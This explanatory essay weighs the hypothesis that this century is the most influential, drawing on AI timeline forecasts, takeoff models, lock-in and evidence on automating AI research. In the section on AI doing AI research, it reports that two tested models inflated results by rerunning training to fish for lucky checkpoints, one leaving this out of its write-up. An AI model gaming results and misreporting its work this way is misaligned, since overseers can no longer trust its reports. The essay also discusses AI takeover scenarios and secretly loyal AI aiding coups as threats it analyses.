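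He did put numbers on related claims when he built a simple model of the future. In the model, by the end of this century civilisation is extinct, is in a viatopia, has locked in a future that falls well short of the best, or still has an open future. To use the model, he had to estimate the chances of extinction and of lock-in this century, and he found both "much higher" than in the past. He said that until he did this, he had not fully updated his other beliefs to reflect his change of mind about AI. He did not give either estimate in the interview.

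The figures he has made public concern neighbouring propositions, and their wording has changed over the years:

| Claim | MacAskill in 2019–20 | MacAskill in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| This is the most influential century | 0.1–1% on the outside view, less than 10% overall | No new figure |
| Existential catastrophe | 1% this century, from all causes | 1–10% from AI, with no date attached |
| Much faster growth | 10% chance of a sudden shift in the next century | More likely than not, given advanced AI |

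His 1–10% estimate for AI was still low for people who worry about the subject, and he called himself one of the optimists. But even its lower end equals his entire 2020 estimate for the 21st century. His changed expectations about growth matter more for the hinge hypothesis, because he had already said in 2020 that a sudden acceleration would make lock-in considerably more likely.

### A third of the uncertainty

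In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. This figure estimates how much of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be is resolved by 2100, not the probability that this century is the most influential. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as institutions that AI systems enforce indefinitely and a global concentration of power.

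Expected reductions in variance add up over time, and their total cannot exceed the initial variance. If this century accounts for a third of that variance, only two-thirds remains for all later centuries together, so at most one of them can have an expected share of more than a third. By this measure, this century ranks first or second among all centuries from now on.

The expected fall in variance this century can differ from the probability that this century is the most influential. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, and that otherwise some later century, which nobody can identify today, does. If early and late outcomes are equally good on average, the expected fall in variance this century is a third, and so is the chance that this century is the most influential. Now suppose instead that every century settles exactly a third of the remaining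 uncertainty. The expected fall this century is the same, but this century is certain to settle more than any later one. MacAskill does not say which case is closer to his own view.

The figure also leaves out influence, since events that nobody could predict or control could settle a great deal in a century. MacAskill recognises this and looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. He thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have such effects.

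Extinction matters less in this essay than in the time of perils view. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. That leaves at most about a 25% chance that our part of the universe would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction would be worth roughly 75% less than it first appears. MacAskill's revised view therefore depends mainly on lock-in, and people who doubt that it is feasible have much less reason to accept his view.

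### Who would have the influence

The 2022 version of the hypothesis ranks people, and MacAskill's recent work points to a small group. In 2025, he said that machine learning researchers have enormous power that they will predictably lose, because they are working to automate their own jobs. Wiblin estimated that between a few thousand and 10,000 of them matter for this purpose. MacAskill suggested they could agree to build the systems that will replace them only on certain conditions, such as a guarantee that the AI would not help with a coup.

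A year later, MacAskill gave another example, the personality and dispositions of AI models, which he now sees as one of the most neglected ways to affect the future (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). He expects AI systems to advise heads of state and do much of the world's work, and only a handful of people inside AI companies decide how those systems behave.

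If he is right, several thousand people alive today could be among the million most influential who will ever live. The hypothesis would then be true of them but not of the billions of other people alive this century. An altruist outside the AI companies would still have to ask how much their money or time could affect what those several thousand people do.

### Sooner is not always more influential

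MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) questions whether influence rises steadily as AI timelines shorten. In the paper, which they describe as a rough research note, they compare three scenarios, in which AI systems take over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, they ask how much good a given strategy would do if that scenario came about. They call this "leverage", which is close to what MacAskill earlier called influence.

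The value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover depends on how much one can reduce it and on how good the future will be without a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would achieve the larger cut. Donors probably would not, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well.

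Waiting also has drawbacks. Taylor and MacAskill rate the 2035 future as 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more control by then. They conclude that the most useful work is probably preventing takeover if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years, and improving the future in other ways if it takes more than ten years.

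All three dates fall in this century, so comparing them cannot change how the century ranks, but it does change the choice an altruist faces. The original case for patience involved a fund that grows 17,000-fold over 200 years. Taylor and MacAskill instead consider a community whose resources have grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow between twofold and sixfold from 2027 to 2035. If MacAskill's expectations about AI are right, the choice is between spending now and spending some years from now, and it can remain close even if this is the most influential century.

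### The other participants

In 2020, Wiblin expected the debate to settle closer to 10%. He ended the 2025 interview by saying that he and others had been right to worry about AI all along, and that he wished they had been less timid and less anxious about being wrong. Like MacAskill, he gave no new probability for the hinge hypothesis.

Ord had less to retract, because his 2019 prior for a decisive event this century was already 5%. MacAskill credits him with the idea that countries should agree not to send spacecraft beyond the solar system without international approval, so that a scramble for resources does not permanently settle who owns them. This suggests that Ord, too, thinks such a moment could come fairly soon. He has also argued that nobody has enough evidence to say when transformative AI will arrive, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

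MacAskill used to think that he and Ord differed mainly in their optimism. By his account, Ord expects a future that avoids near-term catastrophes to achieve about half of its potential value on average, while MacAskill would say something like 10%. When he put both views into his model, the difference had little effect on what he thought people should do. Even on Ord's view, half of the possible value is still at stake after humanity survives, so improving the future is about as important as ensuring survival.

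MacAskill changed his mind partly because of an argument he credits to Shulman, that fully automated industry might eventually grow as fast as a population of fruit flies, which can double its total weight within a week in ideal conditions. MacAskill did not believe it at first but found it more convincing over time. The argument makes a fast transition more plausible, but it does not address Shulman's 2019 suggestion that an altruist in 1960 might have been much better placed than one today.

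## How far AI forecasts have moved and how much that can change the estimate

MacAskill is one of many people who have come to expect advanced AI sooner. In 2021, the forecaster Eli Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2060, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after that year. By January 2026, his median was 2035, as he reports in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). This 25-year shift need not change an estimate of the hinge hypothesis much, because the hypothesis is about a whole century and Lifland already thought in 2021 that transformative AI would probably arrive before 2100.

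### The forecasts behind the 2021 estimate

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, listed the forecasts that he had weighed in reaching his own:

| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Karnofsky's own view | More than 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

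These forecasts are for different events. Most of the surveyed researchers were asked about human-level machine intelligence, and a minority, who were asked a slightly different question, gave much later dates. The biological anchors model forecasts transformative AI, which Cotra said in a 2021 interview would have to make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Karnofsky put all the figures in one table because he thought each event required AI at least as capable as PASTA, his term for AI that automates research. If so, PASTA should arrive no later than the others, and the figures slightly understate its chances.

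### How the dates moved

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra reported that within two years she had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her probability by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%.

The most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most research on AI itself. Previously, she had been picturing AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. If human developers needed ten years to get from a certain point to an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would need only one. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and deep learning had continued to improve as developers scaled it up. She worried about bias in both directions.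 Revising her forecast slowly would protect her reputation for having been reasonable before, but most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and she rarely heard anyone criticise hers for being too short.

Forecasts from larger groups also moved earlier. Ord's *Broad Timelines* describes surveys in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers in 2023 were about 30% sooner than those in 2022. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

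Some individual forecasts have moved earlier and then later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led work on the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of about 2070 in 2018. It fell to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median fell to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035.

Both men then moved their forecasts earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They relied mainly on tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. The length of task that the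 best AI could complete half the time was doubling faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that the speed-up, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up:

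(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months = about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. Methods based on METR's tests and on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead, a colleague of Kokotajlo and Lifland, made a slightly more cautious forecast than the model's. He put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

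All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Anyone using them to estimate the probability of the hinge hypothesis would first have to adjust them for the chance of a slowdown.

In January 2026, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that it would match top human experts across the board. By March, AI had improved so quickly that her forecast for software tasks already looked much too low. In a later post there, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she kept the 10% figure but wrote that full automation was "a lot more likely" within three to five years, and that she no longer knew of any solid trend that ruled it out soon.

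In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), she found that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was well ahead of schedule in mathematics and roughly on schedule in organising events. She did not think this required her to raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, because she had chosen milestones partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

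### Long timelines have become shorter too

In a 2023 dialogue, also called *AI Timelines*, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, remained one of the best-known defenders of long timelines. But by March 2026, when Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated by about 2045.

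People can agree about how fast AI will improve on tests and still disagree about when it will transform the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who thinks the tests are a less meaningful guide to progress towards human-level AI than Lifland does.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives further reasons why AGI could still be far off. Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help, or whether training on tasks with clear right answers, such as coding, makes it much better at messy ones, such as running a shop. Current methods may be unable to teach some crucial abilities. Even if AI did all the research, a shortage of computing power for experiments might keep progress slow. Wiblin's own timelines were about a year shorter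 when he recorded this in July than in January, but he still saw a very real chance of a slower transition lasting until the mid-2030s.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so his forecast adds little independent evidence. The medians of these forecasters are:

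| Forecaster | What arrives | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland | The same | About mid-2033 |
| Alexander | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
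| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

(The first two dates come from the medians of January 2026, brought forward by the year and a half that Kokotajlo and Lifland reported in April.)

Although these forecasters disagree sharply, all their medians fall in the first half of this century. Even Erdil's date is 15 years earlier than the one Karnofsky gave in 2021. A claim about the century depends more on how much probability each forecaster gives to dates after 2100, and some give a fair amount. Ord gives a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than 100 years away, so his probability that it arrives by 2100 must be below 90%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Broad Timelines* points out that Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 10% chance that superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, will arrive after 2195 and 2165 respectively.

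### The effect on Karnofsky's estimate

If the arrival of transformative AI this century were certain, instead of two-thirds likely, Karnofsky's probabilities that people cease to be the main force in world events, and that a lasting galactic civilisation follows, would become:

1 × 1/2 = 1/2, instead of 1/3

1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, instead of 1/6

Both estimates rise by a factor of 1.5. If the other two inputs stay the same, no change in AI timelines can raise them further. A 90% chance of transformative AI by 2100, already the top of the range Karnofsky found reasonable in 2021, gives estimates of 45% and 22.5%.

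A larger increase has to come from the later inputs. Even if transformative AI were certain, each of them would have to rise from 50% to about 71% for the galactic claim to reach 50%. Evidence that AI is close does not by itself show that people will lose control of events or that their successors will build something permanent.

The date does matter in one way, because an earlier arrival leaves more of the century for the rest of the transition. Alexander estimates how long after AGI the world will reach a "point of no return", when people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 50% chance that this takes less than ten years and a 75% chance that it takes less than 50. If AGI arrives in 2034, the chance of reaching that point by 2100 is at least 75%, but if it arrives in 2090, the chance is only 50%. This example shows how an earlier date could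 also raise a later input by half, although Alexander's point of no return is a different event from Karnofsky's second step, which Karnofsky expected "soon afterward" whatever the date.

Redefining transformative AI can change the later inputs to the estimate in ways that are easy to miss. By 2022, Cotra used the term to mean AI that can do AI research, which should arrive sooner than AI that can do all of science. But this definition adds another step between the arrival of transformative AI and the loss of human control. Someone who adopts it, along with its earlier dates, needs to reconsider Karnofsky's 50% for what follows that arrival.

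### The effect on MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill's 2019 range of 0.1–1% leaves far more room for an increase. The Bayes factor needed to reach 10% comes from comparing the odds:

From 0.1%: odds of 1 to 999 become 1 to 9, a factor of 999 / 9 = 111

From 1%: odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 9, a factor of 99 / 9 = 11

News of short timelines would therefore have to be 111 or 11 times as likely if this is the most influential century as if it isn't. MacAskill said only that his overall credence in early 2020 was "less than 10%". If it was 5%, a factor of about two would be enough.

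How large could the factor be? Let *H* be the hinge hypothesis and *E* the fact that AI transforms the world this century. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E*)

P(*E* given *H*) cannot be more than 1, so learning *E* can multiply the probability of *H* by at most 1/P(*E*). For someone who had given *E* a two-thirds chance, the limit is 1.5, the same as in Karnofsky's calculation. Raising the probability of *H* from 0.1% to 10% is a hundredfold increase, which is possible only for someone who had given *E* a chance of 1% or less. Raising it from 1% to 10% is possible only for someone who had given *E* a chance of 10% or less.

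MacAskill gave a 10% chance to a sudden shift to faster growth. If he had learned in 2020 that the shift was definitely coming, that could have raised a 1% chance that this century is the most influential to at most 10%, or a 0.1% chance to at most 1%. The increase would have been that large only if he also thought this century could not be the most influential without the shift, but he considered lock-in possible even without advanced AI.

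In practice, people have seen forecasts and test results, not the arrival of transformative AI, and these are weaker evidence. Cotra calculated a Bayes factor for her own change of mind. Going from 15% to 35% for transformative AI by 2036 implies that what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as likely if AI would arrive by then as if it would not:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

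If this evidence affects the odds of the hinge hypothesis only through the date of AI's arrival, it can at most triple them, raising a probability of 1% to about 3%. Multiplying the odds by 111 would take more than four such updates, each based on new evidence.

The factor will usually be well below these limits, because AI could arrive soon without settling the future. It might transform the economy, as electricity did, while leaving the decisive choices to later generations. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes more than 50 years after AGI. Even at that point, he puts the chance that the first AIs to reach it want to eliminate humanity at 20%. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a further 30% chance that they permanently limit human potential in some other way. Together, these come to 44%:

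0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.44

In some of the remaining 56%, something good might become permanent, which could also make the hinge hypothesis true. But in the rest, very powerful AI arrives and the most influential time is still to come. Someone who takes these latter futures seriously should expect much of today's AI news whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the news had a 90% chance of arriving if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The news would then multiply the odds of the hypothesis by three, raising a probability of 0.1% to 0.3%, or 1% to 2.9%. To multiply the odds by 111, the chance of the news if the hypothesis is false would have to be about 0.8% instead of 30%. Few people who followed AI in 2021 could have given such a low figure, since the researchers in Karnofsky's table gave human-level AI about a 20% chance by 2036.

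### Trusting a different kind of argument

A larger increase is possible if the news changes how much someone trusts inside-view reasoning. For example, someone might give 10% weight to the reasoning that leads to Karnofsky's one-sixth, and 90% to the reasoning that leads to 0.1%:

(0.1 × 16.7%) + (0.9 × 0.1%) = about 1.8%

If they raise the weight on Karnofsky's reasoning from 10% to 60%, their probability that this century is the most influential becomes about 10%, although neither argument has changed. This shifts the odds between the two ways of reasoning from 1:9 to 6:4, which requires a Bayes factor of 13.5. A series of successful predictions could plausibly provide evidence that strong.

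MacAskill's change of mind is more like this than like an update on a date, since he was impressed by how well inside-view reasoning had predicted events. But predicting how quickly AI will improve mainly tests the first step of Karnofsky's argument. Someone could do that very well without having any special insight into whether a civilisation can last for billions of years. The extra trust should therefore apply more to the two-thirds probability of the first step than to the one-half probabilities of the next two, and the two-thirds can rise by a factor of 1.5 at most.

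### This decade and this century

Shorter timelines do much more for claims about the next ten years. Lifland's forecasts show the difference well, because in 2021 they were roughly the same as Karnofsky's. By January 2026, he gave a 50% chance to AI that matches top experts by the start of 2035. The two forecasts use different definitions, but they are close enough for a rough comparison. Multiplying each by Karnofsky's two later inputs, which together come to one quarter, gives the chance that transformative AI arrives by a certain date and leads to a lasting galactic civilisation:

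| AI arrives | On the 2021 forecast | On the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2035 | 10% × 1/4 = 2.5% | 50% × 1/4 = 12.5% |
| By 2100 | 2/3 × 1/4 = 17% | At most 25% |

The figure for the coming decade rises fivefold, while the figure for the century rises by at most half. Most of the change comes from moving probability from the second half of the century to the next few years.

A delay in AI would also weaken the claim about the decade more than the claim about the century. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2100, and it has not arrived by 2035. The claim that it would arrive by then would be wrong, but if nothing else changes their mind, their probability for 2100 falls only to 80%, because 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points lie between those dates. Wiblin gives one reason to expect a larger fall. By 2030, AI companies will be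 using such a large share of the world's computer chips that they will no longer be able to expand by taking chips from phones and games, so progress may slow.

None of this shows that the coming decade is the most influential. That claim has to meet the same tests as the claim about the century, and there are ten times as many decades as centuries to compare. People might also have more influence a few years before AI transforms the world than when it does, just as the founders of a new field often have more influence on it than people who join later.

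### What the dates mean for spending and saving

The next few years matter most to someone choosing between giving now and giving slightly later. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. At a real return of 5% a year, £100 grows to about £128 in that time. If money will be useless once transformative AI arrives, and equally useful at any time before then, the expected value of waiting is:

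0.8 × £128 = about £102

On these assumptions, waiting five years is almost exactly as good as giving today. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If money stopped being useful once that happened, the expected value of waiting would fall to £64. A different forecast for the next five years could therefore reverse a donor's decision, even if their probability for the century stayed the same.

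The same reasoning applies to work that takes years to have an impact. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, which would take about five years to have an impact. But a 1 in 5 chance of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. The commenter replied that most of them should concentrate on short timelines, because fewer people are working on the problem now, AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, and such work is usually still useful if AI takes longer.

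Short timelines make less difference to a fund meant to last for centuries than one might expect. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by 2195. A fund started in 2026 and growing at 5% a year would be about 3,800 times as large by then. Even if the money were useful only in that case, the expected useful amount would be about 380 times the original sum. This ignores diminishing returns and the considerable chance that the fund would be lost. But on these figures, to justify spending now, a donor would still have to believe that money does hundreds of times as much good today as it would in 2195 if superintelligence had not arrived.

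## Whether a fast AI transition would make this century the most influential

Even if transformative AI were certain to arrive by 2100, Karnofsky's two estimates would rise by only half. What happens after it arrives can change them further, and that depends partly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable. In a fast takeoff, this transition takes months or a few years. It could bring many of history's remaining turning points into this century, and it might give one country or company a lead so large that nobody could ever take power back from it.

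Suppose someone thinks that transformative AI has a 50% chance of settling the long-run future this century if the takeoff is fast, and a 15% chance if it is slow. If they think a fast takeoff is 20% likely, the overall chance is:

(0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 15%) = 22%

If they come to think that a fast takeoff is 80% likely, it becomes:

(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 15%) = 43%

The estimate nearly doubles, although the expected date of AI's arrival has not changed. It rises only because this person already believed that a fast takeoff was much more likely than a slow one to determine the future. The numbers are invented, and the gap between 50% and 15% needs as much support as the forecast of takeoff speed.

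### Years of progress per year

Disagreements about the dangers of AI used to be mostly about when it would arrive. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI now expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She thinks the usual definition of takeoff speed, the time from AGI to superintelligence, is too slippery to make this clear.

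She proposes a different measure, based on a scenario in which AI becomes able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The measure is the number of years of progress those fields would then make in each calendar year, compared with their average pace over the past 20 years or so.

If AI sped up technological progress tenfold, a century's worth of technology would arrive in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this pace in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion". They argue that AI could bring very rapid technological development even if it never entered a runaway loop of improving its own software, and even if developers soon stopped adding computing power. It would be enough for AI to become a real substitute for human researchers.

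If AI systems improved AI in a runaway loop, the change would be faster still. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes these explosions by how much of AI production they involve. In a software explosion, AI systems write better AI software, which runs on existing chips. In the second type, they also design better chips, and in a "full-stack" explosion they manufacture more chips as well. Explosions that involve hardware might start more gradually, but they could become very fast even if the software explosion fizzled out. Davidson and his colleagues think effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software, could increase by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

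### Estimates of how fast it would go

The most detailed model of a software explosion is in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). It begins when AI can do all AI research, and it has three uncertain inputs: how much faster software improves at first, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range they considered plausible. They estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

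The third input, how far software could improve, is the least reliable. To estimate it, the modellers asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain software might become, then had others review the guesses. One of the modellers later called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed with a critic that the range should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

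The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* gives a more concrete forecast, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, this takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis of newer data had raised the figure to 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to about 16 months.

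This test checks the years before the takeoff and extends the result to the takeoff itself. Before accounting for any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow because computing power and the human workforce would grow more slowly. The accuracy of a takeoff forecast depends mainly on its estimate of how much AI would help, and the record for 2025 contains little information about that.

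All these figures are for progress in AI, while Cotra's measure is for progress in physical technology. JS Denain and Anson Ho, whose essay is summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), complain that forecasts of nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft often rest entirely on AI becoming more capable. The forecasters rarely analyse how hard these technologies are to build. Denain and Ho recommend studying the engineering directly, with explicit assumptions about what AI can do. Without that work, we can't convert a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year into a probability of a century of technological progress in ten years.

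### AI research done by AI in 2026

A software explosion needs AI that can do AI research, and evidence about this ability now comes from inside AI companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team looked at internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

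The estimate of a twofold speedup is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

Some forecasters changed their minds within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had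 given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause, though Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Experiments in which AI does research without human help have gone much less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that, and even this improvement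 seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky variation. Fable 5 privately described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention them in its write-up. A person therefore had to check everything, which reduces the time such a system saves. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training but also failed to match it. Their difficulty was carrying out a known idea rather than coming up with a new one. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was still "far from automating AI R&D", though it was improving exceptionally fast.

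Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged both results and rejected them. When the company Prime Intellect had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, none found a fundamentally new method, although the best models did much better than the rest.

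These experiments don't contradict METR's finding. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments for people who choose the questions and check the answers, but as long as it needs those people, they limit how far the pace can rise. Davidson and Houlden's model starts only when AI no longer needs them, so its 60% is conditional on reaching that point, and the experiments suggest that the AI models tested had not reached it. In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make it possible to automate AI research fully, though it did not consider its measurements of the model robust. By November, however, METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

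### From a short lead to lasting control

A fast takeoff can turn a small lead into a large one. The leading AI companies now overtake one another often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 stayed ahead of its rivals longer than any model since, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current pace. In those three months, the leading company might be able to do things that its rivals could not resist.

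Some kinds of AI takeoff are more likely than others to put one group in charge. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because it needs only chips that somebody already has. A full-stack explosion also needs mines, factories and power stations, so they expect it to spread power across many countries and industries. Someone can therefore expect AI to transform the world quickly and still doubt that one group will end up in charge.

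A temporary monopoly on power doesn't by itself lock in values, because even an institution with a loyal automated staff would still face rivals. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident in the stability of an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and equip to defend itself. They think it could last for at least millions of years. A fast takeoff matters here because it might give one group the same dominance without anyone's agreement.

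They give no probability for this. The closest published estimate is Karnofsky's, which puts at least a 50% chance on whatever replaces humans being able to build a stable galactic civilisation. The probability of lock-in also depends on whether anyone gains enough power, wants to make their values permanent and succeeds before someone stops them. If each of these three steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5%.

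Lock-in might not need a fast takeoff either. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways AI could help a small group seize a state, including better surveillance and AI systems secretly loyal to someone planning a coup. The group would not need to invent new physical technology first. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* also contains a more general version of the lock-in view, which MacAskill credits to Shulman. On this version, the most pivotal time is when people learn to engineer the motives and values of the next generation. AI, genetic engineering and advanced brainwashing are all ways to do that. People could acquire this ability slowly, over several decades, and still do so within this century.

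### If other revolutions follow

In 2021, a commenter on Karnofsky's series granted that AI might bring a revolution as big as the industrial one, and asked how many more of that size would come before a stable galactic civilisation. The commenter thought that, depending on the answer, the probability that this is the most important century might be ten times lower, or even a hundred times lower if the later revolutions were likely to matter more.

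Suppose four revolutions as large as AI follow it, one in each of four later centuries, and all five are equally likely to be the most important. The chance that this century contains the most important one is then 1 in 5, or 20%. The later revolutions cut the chance fivefold, and a tenfold cut would take nine of them. If each of the four is twice as likely as AI to be the most important, the chance is 1 in 9, or about 11%.

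Another participant answered that AI could make this the most important century without being bigger than everything that comes after it. By comparison, the participant argued, the thousand years following the industrial revolution are likely to be the most important millennium because so much of all remaining growth and technical change will probably happen in them. It hardly matters for this argument whether industry, farming or AI counts as the largest single revolution. The participant thought it more likely than not that other revolutions as important as AI would come. The participant also saw a good chance that AI would speed things up enough to bring a large fraction of them into the same century, and saw no real way to argue that this probability was as low as 10%.

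If three of the four later revolutions happen before 2100, this century contains four of the five, and its chance rises from 20% to 80%. Making the later ones twice as likely to be the most important now has almost no effect, since the chance is then 7 in 9, or 78%. Someone who gives a 50% chance to this acceleration, and otherwise expects the revolutions to be spread out, would get:

(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 50%

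With only a 10% chance of acceleration, the result would be 26%.

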